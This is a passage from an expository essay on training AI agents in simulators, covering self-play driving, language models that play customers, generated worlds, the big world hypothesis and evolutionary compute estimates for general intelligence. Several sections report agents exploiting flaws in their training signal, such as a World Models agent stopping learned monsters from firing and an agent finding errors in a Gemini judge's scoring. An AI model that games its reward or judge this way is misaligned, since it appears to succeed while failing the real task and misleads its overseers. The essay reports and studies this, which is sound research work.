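Self-play has a further problem that better physics can't solve. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, so the two conventions earn the same reward. Self-play will settle on one of them, but nothing in the simulator makes it the one local people use. Go doesn't have this problem, because a good move doesn't depend on the opponent's cooperation.

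Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human driving it takes to fix this. They gave their agent a very simple reward of +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They also trained a second network, τ, to imitate a small sample of human driving. The agent π then learned by self-play to minimise

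L_RL + λ · D(τ ‖ π)

The first term is the usual RL objective. D measures how far the agent's action probabilities differ from those of the imitating network in the situations the agent meets, and λ sets the size of the penalty. AlphaStar's training used a similar penalty for departing from human play.

The researchers then placed each agent among replays of recorded human traffic.

| Training | Human driving imitated | Collisions it caused | Left the road | Succeeded |
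|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Training on half an hour of human driving cut the collisions the agent caused by two-thirds, and using 30 hours brought no clear further reduction. The agent imitated 1/2,500 as much driving as SMART did, but it had about 63 years of practice in simulation. SMART's success rate was low mostly because it failed to reach the destination. Collisions and leaving the road together account for at most 6 of the 35 percentage points it lost.

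Adding human data reduced collisions, but the agent left the road more often than it did with self-play alone, so its overall success rate hardly changed. The scenarios lasted nine seconds, and the replayed drivers couldn't react to the agent. The version with no human driving to imitate still used human data, because its maps, starting positions and destinations came from Waymo's recordings.

Researchers disagree about how closely an agent should follow human driving. *SPACeR* (2025) treats divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and guides its agent with a large model of human driving. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that penalties for departing from human driving keep an agent from exploring beyond recorded behaviour. *SHRED* (2026) tries to make self-play more realistic without demonstrations by giving cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate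 rewards, goals and ways of moving, whereas Gigaflow's pedestrians steer like small vehicles.

People can also write conventions into the reward instead of demonstrating them. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned reward terms in Gigaflow, including penalties for driving in reverse and for straying from the centre of the lane. Gigaflow's agent was trained without human driving data, but its designers drew on their own knowledge of human driving when they wrote the reward.

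### Language models that play customers

Developers who train customer-service agents often have a language model play the customer, as in the AutoForge environments. A customer is harder to simulate than a driver because a customer can say anything.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests for an airline and an online shop. Both groups dealt with the same agent on the same 165 tasks.

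The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Most general-purpose models were easier customers, and with some of them its success rate rose as high as 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues found several differences that could explain this:

- People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, but GPT-4o did so in only 1%.
- GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people.
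- Simulated customers tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, while people often left the agent to ask.
- When the conversation went badly, people were more likely to complain, and simulated customers were more likely to suggest another approach.

In 1,000 turns of practice with GPT-4o, an agent would see about 10 short messages instead of 290. It would get little practice at asking for missing details, however long it trained.

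To summarise the differences, Zhou and colleagues averaged six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four of the scores compare behaviour, using the formula

100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is how often the model does something and H is how often people do. GPT-4o's politeness, for example, scores 48. The other two scores compare how often the agent succeeded and how customers rated it. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, but the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored only 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably better at it. GPT-5 scored 72.4, almost the same as the much smaller GPT-4o-mini at 72.1. Telling a model about the differences didn't help either, at least in a small test, where its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

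τ-bench's reward also often conflicted with customers' judgments. The reward depends on whether the agent left the company's database in the correct state. Of the conversations that failed this check, customers considered 71% successful, and of those that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some disagreement is expected, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the company's rules forbid. But an agent trained only on the database check gets no signal about whether it was slow, confusing or annoying.

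In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated customers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on the hardest ones. The simulated customers were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an agent trained with them might serve some groups worse than others.

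Both studies used simulated customers to test agents, not to train them, so the harm to training is inferred. The people in Zhou and colleagues' study were also acting out instructions, and a customer who has really lost a suitcase may be less patient than they were.

### Worlds generated frame by frame

Programmers can't write a simulator for every place an agent might go. A world model can generate new places on request. Genie 3, which DeepMind announced in August 2025, creates a world from a written description or an image, and a person or an agent can then move around in it with a keyboard and mouse. Each new frame comes from a prediction of the form

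p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, a₁, …, aₜ, c)

Here x₁ to xₜ are the frames so far, a₁ to aₜ are the actions, and c is the description. The model generates a frame, receives the next action and adds both to the history, repeating this 24 times a second.

An ordinary game keeps a list of every object and its position. Genie 3 has no such list, so if an agent turns away from a tree and back, the tree will still be there only if the model uses the earlier frames. DeepMind said at the launch that its worlds stayed largely consistent for a few minutes and that the model could retain details for up to about a minute. An agent can practise walking to a landmark in a few minutes, but longer tasks such as storing food for the winter would not fit.

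DeepMind has tested an agent called SIMA 2 in these worlds. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes it as a version of the language model Gemini that learned mostly from recordings of people playing video games, followed by RL in the same games. Without this training, two Gemini models succeeded at 3.2% and 7.0% of the tasks in those games. SIMA 2 could find its way to places of interest in realistic Genie 3 worlds that it had never seen, though this was a demonstration with no success rate. It shows that skills from games carry over to a generated world, but not whether skills learned in a generated world carry over to reality.

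The SIMA team also reports that the agent can improve through its own practice in Genie 3 worlds. It describes the method in most detail for ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 hadn't trained on. One copy of Gemini proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another copy of Gemini scores video of the attempts from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trains on its scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, its scores rose above 50, the threshold for success, and sometimes exceeded those of human players. However, the same kind of judge gave both these scores and the ones used in training. The team had checked the judge against human preferences on a small set of videos, but an agent in training can find errors in the judge's scoring that such a check misses. Dreamer 4's results in the actual game of Minecraft are better evidence that practice in a generated world is useful.

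### How an agent comes to exploit a model's errors

Training rewards whatever scores well in the simulator, including actions that score well only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose an agent compares ten plans that are equally good in reality, and the world model's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The plan that looks best will look about 15 points better than it is, on average. If the agent compares 1,000 such plans, the figure rises to about 32 points. Comparing more plans therefore leads to larger overestimates, even with the same model.

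Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) observed this in *World Models* when they trained an agent inside a learned version of a shooting game where the player must dodge fireballs. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the learned monsters from firing. It survived an average of 2,086 steps in the learned game but only 193 in the real one, slightly fewer than a player that moved at random. The researchers then made the model's predictions more random, so the trick no longer worked every time. The agent's average fell to 918 steps in the learned game but rose to 1,092 in the real one.

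This remedy resembles domain randomisation, because an agent can't rely on an error that keeps changing. Another remedy is to let the agent act in the real environment and retrain the model on what happens, as DreamerV3 did in Minecraft. If the agent has found a trick that works only in the model, the new data will show the trick failing. This is harder for a model like Genie 3, whose worlds don't correspond to any particular place, because there may be no real environment to check them against.

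### The big world hypothesis

Each of these remedies assumes that people can make a simulator good enough. Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis implies that there will always be something important missing. Their case against training in a simulator and then stopping can be set out in six steps:

1. The world contains far more than any agent can observe, store or compute. It includes billions of people and many other computers.
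2. A simulator runs on a computer that is itself a small part of the world, so it has to leave things out too.
3. More computing power won't close the gap.
4. Some of what the simulator leaves out affects which actions are best.
5. People can't identify all of these omissions in advance, and new ones appear as the world changes.
6. An agent that stops learning when it leaves the simulator will therefore make avoidable mistakes, so it should keep learning from the world.

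The first two steps are hard to dispute. *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* describes a formal setting in which an agent of any size is limited because it is part of its environment. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports the third step. It argues that more computing power also lets agents sense the world in finer detail, so the number of things to model grows along with the capacity to model them. Other people's machines also become more complex.

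*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that as models grow, their internal representations converge on a shared picture of reality. If that picture were accurate enough, an agent could train in worlds generated from it and then act in the real one without further learning. But models' representations can converge and still be wrong, particularly if the models learn from the same data. For example, the 31 simulated customers came from many developers, and most were too cooperative.

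The evidence from crude simulators bears on the fourth step. Gigaflow leaves out nearly everything about a city except its roads, signals and moving shapes, yet the agent trained in it beat systems built for each benchmark. Swift learned to race in a simulator that needed only small corrections. In both cases the world was far bigger than the simulator, but the skill depended on only a few quantities, and the agent could see and correct many of its errors as it acted. The size of the world is therefore a poor guide to the fidelity a particular skill requires.

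Experience with driving gives mixed support to the fifth step. Sisask and colleagues didn't foresee the trick with the oncoming lane, and they found it by watching recordings of failures one at a time, which is slow, as Javed has suggested. But many of the fixes were easy once people knew what was missing, such as a limit on tyre grip or half an hour of human driving. The team also found the problems by testing in a second simulator, which can't reveal anything that both simulators leave out.

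The driving tests were too short to show what happens as the world changes. The nuPlan and Waymax scenarios take 8 to 14 seconds, and a CARLA route takes a few minutes. A car in service for ten years will meet new vehicles, road layouts and driving habits. Javed and Sutton's argument is strongest for agents like this and for agents that deal with people all day. It is much weaker for a drone on a fixed track. Even where the argument holds, it supports continuing to learn after simulator training and doesn't rule out starting in a simulator.

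## Whether a simulated world could produce general intelligence

Racing a drone and driving around Tartu are narrow skills. Ineffable Intelligence plans a far more ambitious simulated world, in which an agent would acquire general intelligence, the ability to handle a very wide range of tasks, including tasks unlike any in its training. People have this ability. They can learn calculus, for example, although none of their distant ancestors needed it to survive. The main reason to think a simulated world could produce this ability without human data is that natural selection did so when it produced humans.

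Some researchers use this fact to put a limit on the cost:

1. Natural selection produced general intelligence.
2. People can estimate how much computation that took.
3. A simulation could repeat the process with about that much computation.
4. So the estimate is an upper limit on the computation needed to build a general intelligence.

Step 3 implicitly assumes that evolution would succeed again if someone reran it. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes this argument from a looser one, in which evolution's success shows only that the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it somehow. The looser argument doesn't need a simulated world, but it gives no estimate of the compute required. Both arguments fail if evolution on Earth was extraordinarily lucky.

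### Counting the work of neurons

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known estimate in a 2020 report on when AI might transform the world. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* quotes her calculation, which multiplies the time since the first neurons by the computation that all animal brains perform in a second:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The figure of 10²⁵ comes from nematodes, or tiny worms. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ of them were alive at any moment, each performing about 10,000 operations a second. Today's seven billion people add nearly as much, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, but people did not exist for almost all of the period. The total over the whole period is about five quadrillion times the computation that OpenAI is thought to have used to train GPT-4.

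Cotra dated the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, which is nearly 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds. Doubling the total would hardly matter, because estimates of the number of worms alone vary by a factor of 100.

Shulman and Bostrom assumed 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years and calculated that a computer would need 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second to simulate them all in one year. The range is wide because a detailed model of a neuron takes billions of times as much computation as a crude one. The lower figure appears to be a mistake, since the simplest model they mention uses one operation per neuron per second, which gives 10³⁴. With that correction, the total for the year is between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. They concluded that even a century of hardware progress at the recent rate wouldn't be enough.

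A designer could avoid a lot of this work. Natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence, and much of it went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that have always been lethal also keep recurring. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so a cleverer animal may leave fewer descendants. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could save many orders of magnitude, but they couldn't say whether it would be 5, 10 or 25. The same uncertainty applies to Cotra's figure, so it is a plausible upper bound on the neural computation but a poor estimate of how much a designer would need.

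### The world around the neurons

Nuño Sempere, whose Minecraft figure appeared earlier, objects that the calculation includes only the brains. Neurons fire in response to something, so a simulation also has to compute what each animal sees, touches and eats. Evolution took place in an environment that already existed, but a programmer would have to simulate one, just as AlphaGo's developers had to simulate the board as well as the network.

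Cotra had considered how much computation the environment would need. A reader's comment on *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* quotes her saying that it needs almost none when a model learns from text. Even if training required a rich simulated world, she thought the agent would probably still use most of the computation, because game-playing agents already used about as much as their games did and larger agents would use more.

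This reasoning works for large agents but not for worms. Minecraft takes far more computation than a small network that plays it, and a nematode's brain takes even less than that network, at 10,000 operations a second. If every worm had its own copy of Minecraft, the games would take 50 million times as much computation as the worms' brains, and the total would rise from 10⁴¹ to about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

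Worms share a world, however, and one commenter calculated how detailed a shared world could be. If the brains take 10²⁵ operations a second, adding 4 × 10²⁴ for the environment raises the total by only 40%, which is negligible in an estimate this rough. The Earth's surface covers 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so each square metre gets

4 × 10²⁴ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 10¹⁰ operations a second

A square 10 metres on each side would get about 10¹², which is roughly what a good graphics card can do and more than Sempere allowed for a game of Minecraft. The commenter thought this was probably enough for detailed physics.

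The same compute budget leaves little for each animal. Each square would contain about 200 million worms, leaving about 4,000 operations a second to simulate everything that happens to each one. Giving every worm the equivalent of a modest graphics card would multiply the compute needed for the environment by about ten million. The commenter doubted that worms mattered so much and suggested a card for each human-sized creature instead. But if worms matter so little that their surroundings can be crude, it isn't clear why the budget should be based on their neurons.

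Sempere and others raised several practical problems with this plan:

- Animals, water and air move between squares, so the graphics cards would have to keep exchanging information. Putting more computation where the animals are would save work, but the world would then have to stay consistent as the level of detail changed.
- Generations have to follow one another, so running more worlds side by side doesn't make any of them finish sooner. Even at SmallSatSim's speed of 134 times real time, 600 million years of evolution would take about 4.5 million years.
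- Cotra's forecast assumed that better algorithms would steadily reduce the computation needed. Simulators may not improve as quickly as learning algorithms. Moving a game onto a GPU, as with Craftax, gives a large speedup, but developers can do it only once.

The commenter agreed that the simulation would take an enormous amount of time, but replied that the question was only whether it would work if somebody ran it. That is a fair defence of the estimate as a thought experiment. But if the simulation would take that long, computation alone wouldn't be enough to carry out the plan.

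In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to quantify Sempere's objection but gave up after about 20 hours because they couldn't work out how the required compute would grow as more things in the simulated world interacted. They also noticed a deeper problem with finding the simplest world that would be enough. The evolution anchor is persuasive because it describes what evolution actually took, but researchers who shrink the planet and remove most of its species are guessing at what might have been enough.

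### Counting energy instead

One way to avoid separating brains from their surroundings is to ask how much computation the Earth's energy could support. Ahuja and Schmidt describe such an estimate by Ege Erdil, later a founder of Mechanize. Erasing one bit of information takes at least

E = k T ln 2

joules, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, a fixed number that links temperature to energy. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of outer space, this is 3 × 10⁻²³ joules. The Earth receives about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, enough for some 10⁴⁷ erasures. Erdil reduced this by about 11 orders of magnitude, because the Earth is much warmer than space, each FLOP takes hundreds of erasures, real systems are far from the theoretical limit, and most sunlight does nothing for evolution. That left 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

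Ahuja and Schmidt estimated 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the efficiency of the human brain instead of the theoretical limit, and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the efficiency of the whole human body. They expect the average organism to be less efficient than either, so they treat 2 × 10⁴⁰ as an upper limit. They published the work as a draft they had not fully checked.

| What the estimate covers | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
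| Energy, at the efficiency of a human body | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Neurons, mostly in worms | 10⁴¹ |
| Neurons, from crude to very detailed models | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Energy, reduced from the theoretical limit | 10⁴⁵ |
| Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10⁶⁰ |

The last figure comes from a blogger who allowed one operation per second for each atom, a rate Ahuja and Schmidt think is far too low.

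The close agreement between the first two rows doesn't answer Sempere's objection, because the energy estimate probably leaves out the environment too. As Ahuja and Schmidt point out, simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. A stone falls without anyone calculating its path, but a simulation has to calculate it. The energy that reached the Earth is therefore not an upper limit on the energy a computer would need to simulate it.

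Few people would insist on simulating every atom. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that copying nature closely is even the best approach, and suggest an artificial world that rewards abstract reasoning more than fast reflexes. Such a world might need very little computation, as theorem provers do. But the more it differs from the Earth, the less evidence evolution's success provides that it would work.

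### Whether evolution was lucky

Even if general intelligence evolves on only one in a million Earth-like planets, every intelligent species will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, because the planets where it failed have no observers. This observation selection effect means that people can't infer from their own existence that evolution would probably succeed again. At odds of one in a million, rerunning a 10⁴¹-FLOP simulation until it succeeded would take about 10⁴⁷ FLOP on average. Shulman and Bostrom consider odds as low as one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, at which no feasible amount of rerunning would help.

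How much people can infer depends on an unsettled question in probability. Shulman and Bostrom explain it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, ten people wake up in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people wake up in rooms 1 to 1,000. A woman finds that she is in room 7. According to the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random choice from everyone who exists. After heads, everybody is in one of the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% of people are, so she should think heads is 100 times as likely. If she also accepts the self-indication assumption, her existence is evidence for the outcome with more people. This favours tails by 100 to 1, which cancels the first effect and makes the two outcomes equally likely.

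With self-sampling alone, the fact that humans evolved is almost no evidence about how hard it was, since every evolved observer would find the same thing. Adding the self-indication assumption makes easy evolution overwhelmingly more likely, because it would produce far more observers. But it would be unwise to base an engineering estimate on self-indication, because anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us would then have to be certain that we live in one.

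Observers will always find intelligence in their own ancestry, but this selection effect doesn't guarantee that they will find it in other branches of life. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also developed large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows, whose lineage separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools too, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift out a bucket of food. Evolution has therefore gone from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals several times.

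The timing of evolution is informative too. Call a step hard if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If n hard steps must happen in order, and all of them do happen within a habitable period T, the probability that they are finished by an earlier time t is

(t / T)ⁿ

Humans appeared with perhaps 1.1 billion of the Earth's 5.5 billion habitable years left. If evolving intelligence took seven hard steps, only 21% of the planets where it evolved would have produced it this early, and with 20 steps only about 1% would have. So there were probably few hard steps. On planets where intelligence evolved, the hard steps also tend to be spread evenly through the habitable period, so it is very unlikely that more than one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

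This evidence limits how many improbable steps there were, but not how improbable each one was. A step with odds of one in a trillion would look the same afterwards as a step with odds of one in ten. The prospects for a simulation depend on which steps were improbable. If they were the origin of life or of the first neurons, programmers can skip them by starting with artificial neurons, but they can't skip the step from clever animals to humans. No other species is known to have taken that step, but this is weak evidence that it was hard, because the first species to take it tends to occupy the niche that a second would need. Humans have driven many competitors extinct, including every other hominid.

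Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil put the correction for luck at between zero and six orders of magnitude. No correction is needed if the important abilities all appeared in the last 10 million years, since that is too short to contain a typical hard step. The upper figure is smaller than the number of planets where intelligence failed to evolve, because a developer can do better than rerun the same simulation and wait for a lucky result. For example, running one simulation for longer is likely to achieve more than running many short ones and choosing the best.

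### Easy paths and hard paths

The AI researcher Richard Ngo contrasts two hypotheses about designing training environments. Under what he calls the easy paths hypothesis, many environments would lead an agent to general intelligence. Under the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, and most would leave the agent with a collection of narrow skills, however long it trained.

An environment provides an easy path to general intelligence only if general intelligence does much better in it than narrow skill and small improvements lead to general intelligence. The second condition can fail even when the first is met, as with the StarCraft agent that stops building aircraft before it learns to use them. Similarly, a general reasoner might be the best possible agent in some world but never appear, because every early attempt at reasoning is slower than a good reflex.

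Ngo's main evidence for hard paths is the history of AI. People once expected a program would need general intelligence to play chess at a high level. Programs then mastered chess, Go and StarCraft without it, because training rewards only success at the task. Training on many tasks helps, but no set of tasks can include everything a general intelligence should be able to do.

Ngo also proposes a thought experiment in which a species is given as many neurons as a human has, with no increase in brain weight or energy use. Its body stays the same, but its brain can evolve for a hundred million years without any contact with people. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many species should end up able to do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Ngo expects that most wouldn't. Some are too solitary to benefit from language, and others have no limbs that could use complicated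 tools. Others would soon be able to exploit their neighbours so well that further intelligence brought little benefit.

Unlike the neuron counts, the thought experiment separates brain size from the demands of the environment. But it produces an intuition rather than a measurement, and the octopuses and crows give some reason to be more optimistic than Ngo is. Observer selection also affects that intuition, as he acknowledges. Chimpanzees would probably do well, but they share most of our history. Even distant species may share something that made human intelligence possible, such as competition for mates or the limited capacity of DNA, which may stop animals from inheriting a separate instinct for every situation. A simulated world wouldn't have these features unless someone thought to include them.

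A simulated world might need to include many things. Ngo mentions large social groups, hunting together, long childhoods, teaching, nimble fingers and the ability to make varied sounds. Nobody knows which of them mattered. Some would also be hard to simulate, since tool use involves the kind of contact between objects that slows physics simulators down.

### What designers can add

Researchers can give an agent harder problems as it improves, reward reasoning directly and put language in its world from the beginning, rather than leave these things to chance. Language probably evolved slowly because an individual gains little from being able to speak or understand it until others can too, but an agent surrounded by human language doesn't face that problem.

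GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, persuaded some people that this makes a large difference. It had learned only to predict text, yet it could attempt a wide range of tasks. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, had regarded hard paths as one of the main reasons to expect general intelligence to take a long time. After GPT-3, he put more weight on the possibility that designing the environment wouldn't be too hard. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought, but he doubted that predicting text would be enough for reasoning. Later models learned to solve olympiad problems by practising with RL after learning from text, which suggests that text was a good start but not enough on its own.

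None of this shows that a simulated world without human data would work. GPT-3 learned from text that people had written, so its success supports using human data at least as much as it supports easy paths. A developer who wants an agent to discover everything for itself can't give Ngo this answer, unless the agents in the simulated world develop their own language.

Other critics denied that environments were holding AI back. One wrote that nobody had failed to solve Go for lack of a good simulator, and that researchers still had plenty of games that no single agent could master. OpenAI hadn't even used all of its text once when it trained GPT-3. Ngo replied that the right test was whether researchers would know what to train on if they had 10,000 times as much computation and algorithms ten years ahead of their own. If they wouldn't, environments would eventually become the bottleneck.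 AI companies now buy environments, which gives his argument some support, but they are buying practice at useful work, such as fixing software, rather than worlds in which intelligence might evolve.

Another commenter thought that a small team with 10 to 100 million dollars could build a world as complex as the one in which humans evolved, since one person had written the core of Minecraft in his spare time. The claim about cost may be right, but a world can be complex without rewarding general intelligence. DreamerV3, for example, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without learning to do much else there.

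### How far the limit holds

Natural selection produced general intelligence, and 10⁴¹ FLOP is a reasonable rough estimate of the computation done by the neurons involved. The weak step is treating this figure as an upper limit, which assumes that simulating the world would take little more computation than simulating the brains in it, and that the process would succeed again without rare luck. Either assumption could be true, but the estimate doesn't establish them. So 10⁴¹ FLOP is the computation needed under favourable assumptions about the environment and luck, and it doesn't account for how much a good designer could reduce it.

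It is also not a prediction of when anyone will build such a system. Cotra gave the evolution estimate a weight of only 10% in her forecast, which also used five others based on things like the human brain and the genome. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the choice among these estimates made little difference. (It gives the evolution figure as 10⁴⁵, but Cotra's own calculation comes to 10⁴¹.) Her forecast centred on the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten now considers too late, mainly because she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year and the actual figure was closer to 200%. Including growth in hardware and spending, the effective computation available for training grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold that she and a later forecaster had assumed, a difference of more than 200-fold over five years.

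A company that trains agents from scratch doesn't need as much computation as evolution used. Its learning algorithm can calculate which changes would improve an agent, instead of relying on random mutations, and its designers don't have to simulate simple animals such as worms. But each of these shortcuts makes the process less like evolution, which is known to have produced general intelligence. Copying evolution faithfully is the approach with the best evidence behind it, but it would take an infeasible amount of compute. An artificial world that needs much less compute might work far better, though its designers would have to train agents in it to show that.

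## Whether existing language and concepts make learning cheaper

Designers can also give an agent the words and ideas that people have already worked out, a shortcut that evolution never had. An agent searches by trying things to see what works, and the claim is that it needs far less search when its environment or training data already contains abstractions shaped by and for human minds than when it has to discover them itself. This counts only the agent's own search, not the centuries people spent developing those abstractions, and it doesn't imply that human abstractions are the best possible.

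### Four ways to save search

Suppose an agent can choose among 10 actions at every step and reaches its goal only if it takes exactly the right 20 in a row. It faces 10²⁰ possible sequences. At a million attempts a second, it would need about three million years to try them all. Now suppose the route passes through four subgoals, five steps apart, such as finding a key and opening a door. Each subgoal has a name, and the agent can check separately whether it has reached it. Each stage then has only 10⁵ possible sequences, so the whole search covers at most

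4 × 10⁵ = 400,000

sequences, which takes less than half a second. With b actions, H steps and k evenly spaced subgoals, the search shrinks from bᴴ sequences to k × b^(H/k).

An agent needs more than the names of subgoals to get this reduction. It must also be able to tell when it has reached a subgoal and get back to it later. An agent that knows the word "key" but can't tell when it has picked one up still has to get all 20 steps right before it learns anything. Including some useless subgoals is much better than leaving out a necessary one. A useless extra subgoal five steps away adds 100,000 sequences, but a missing one leaves a ten-step gap with 10 billion.

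Existing concepts can also reduce search by ruling out actions. If an agent knows that half of the actions at every step are pointless because they walk it into walls or fire, it has 5²⁰ sequences left. That is about a millionth as many as before, but still far too many to try.

Reusable descriptions reduce the search needed for later tasks. A robot that understands 10 verbs and 20 nouns can attempt 200 verb-noun instructions, most of which it has never practised. An agent that treats each instruction as a separate task has to learn every new one from scratch.

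Finally, an agent can use the results of past search, passed on through culture. If somebody has already found the 20 actions and written them down, the agent needs only one attempt. Voyager used GPT-4's knowledge of Minecraft partly in this way. A written solution saves more search than the other three kinds of help, but they can also be useful on problems that nobody has solved.

### Why language is cheap once others speak it

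In a reply to Ngo's essay on training environments, one writer described the evolution of language as a chicken-and-egg problem, in which speakers have to put rich meanings into sounds and listeners have to match those sounds to meanings of their own.

A simple model shows the difficulty. Let s be the share of others who can use language, b the benefit if everyone could, and c the cost of having the ability, such as a larger brain. The ability pays when

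s × b > c

If the benefit of language is ten times its drawbacks, it becomes a net advantage once more than 10% of the others have it. The first speaker has nobody to talk to, so the ability is only a disadvantage. The real barrier is probably lower, because relatives often inherit the same mutation and live together. Similarly, many of the abilities needed to build a technological society are useful mainly to someone who already lives in one. The writer suspected that problems like these are why human-like intelligence took so long to evolve.

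Ngo agreed that an agent learning from human text avoids the problem, and changed his essay. The argument explains why an agent can acquire language far more easily than evolution produced it, but it doesn't show how much language helps with a particular task.

Human languages have also had a long time to become learnable. Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith showed how this can happen in a 2008 laboratory study. They taught people made-up words for coloured shapes that moved in different ways, then asked them to name shapes, including some they hadn't seen. Each person's answers, including mistakes, became the lesson for the next person, a process researchers call iterated learning. Over ten generations, people made fewer errors, although nobody was trying to improve the language, because words that people couldn't remember or guess didn't get passed on. In one version of the experiment,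 the languages got easier by losing words, so that many shapes shared a name. When the researchers removed these duplicates from the lessons, the languages instead developed regular parts for colour, shape and movement, which let a learner work out the name of an unfamiliar shape.

This finding supports the idea that human language is a good source of reusable descriptions. However, the languages in the study adapted to people, and different things may be easy for neural networks to learn. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model is trained on, which suggests that human language is far from a perfect fit for these models.

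### Taking concepts away from people

One way to measure how much existing concepts help people learn is to stop people from using them. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a small game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then changed how the game looked without changing its layout or the shortest route to the door. They recruited a separate group of 120 people for each version and didn't tell them the goal.

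| What the players could no longer rely on | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original game) | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| The usual way to climb a ladder | 3.6 | 6 |
| What objects mean, because they are plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Which surfaces look solid or climbable | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| What objects mean, because the pictures mislead | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Which surfaces look solid or climbable, or look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
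| What objects mean and where they are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues | about 20 | about 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Players who recognized the key and door could infer that getting the key was an intermediate goal. When the blocks were hard to find among decoys, players took longer still, because they no longer knew which places were worth visiting. Knowing that distinct objects are interesting therefore seems to have saved more search than knowing what the objects were.

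The hardest version, which hid all the visual cues, took players 11 times as long as the original. Many quit before finishing it, even though the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Some who finished said they could do so only by memorising the game.

To check whether the modified games might simply have been harder to see, Dubey and colleagues made similar changes to a smaller game and trained an RL agent that gets extra reward for reaching situations it can't yet predict. Hiding the meaning of objects, their location or the look of solid surfaces made no significant difference to the agent, but it took nearly twice as many steps when similar surfaces no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the agent's network, which processes similar patches of an image in the same way, so its designers had unintentionally built in one human-like assumption.

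The agent shows that concepts in an environment don't reduce how much a learner has to learn if it doesn't already know them. A key is just coloured pixels to a network with random parameters. Adding doors, tools and signs to a simulated world will therefore not help an agent trained from scratch much, unless it also has some way to learn what they mean.

The study also gives a rough idea of how much of the human advantage these concepts explain. In a simple platform game, people needed about 3,000 actions and the RL agent about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. Replacing the meaningful pictures raised the number for people to 6,500, which roughly halved their advantage, but the agent still needed about 600 times as many actions. The remaining advantage may come from other knowledge, such as how gravity and arrow keys work, or from a better way of learning, and the experiment can't separate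 the two. In the larger game, reversing the arrow keys or turning the whole screen on its side each raised people's time from 1.8 minutes to about 3.

Few of the concepts in the study depend on language. Dubey and colleagues note that babies have a basic notion of objects at two months, begin to group things by similarity at three to five months and recognise individual objects quickly at 18 to 24 months. Players struggled most without the concepts that children acquire earliest. Text may therefore not be the only source of the most valuable concepts, since an agent could perhaps learn what an object is from video or its own experience.

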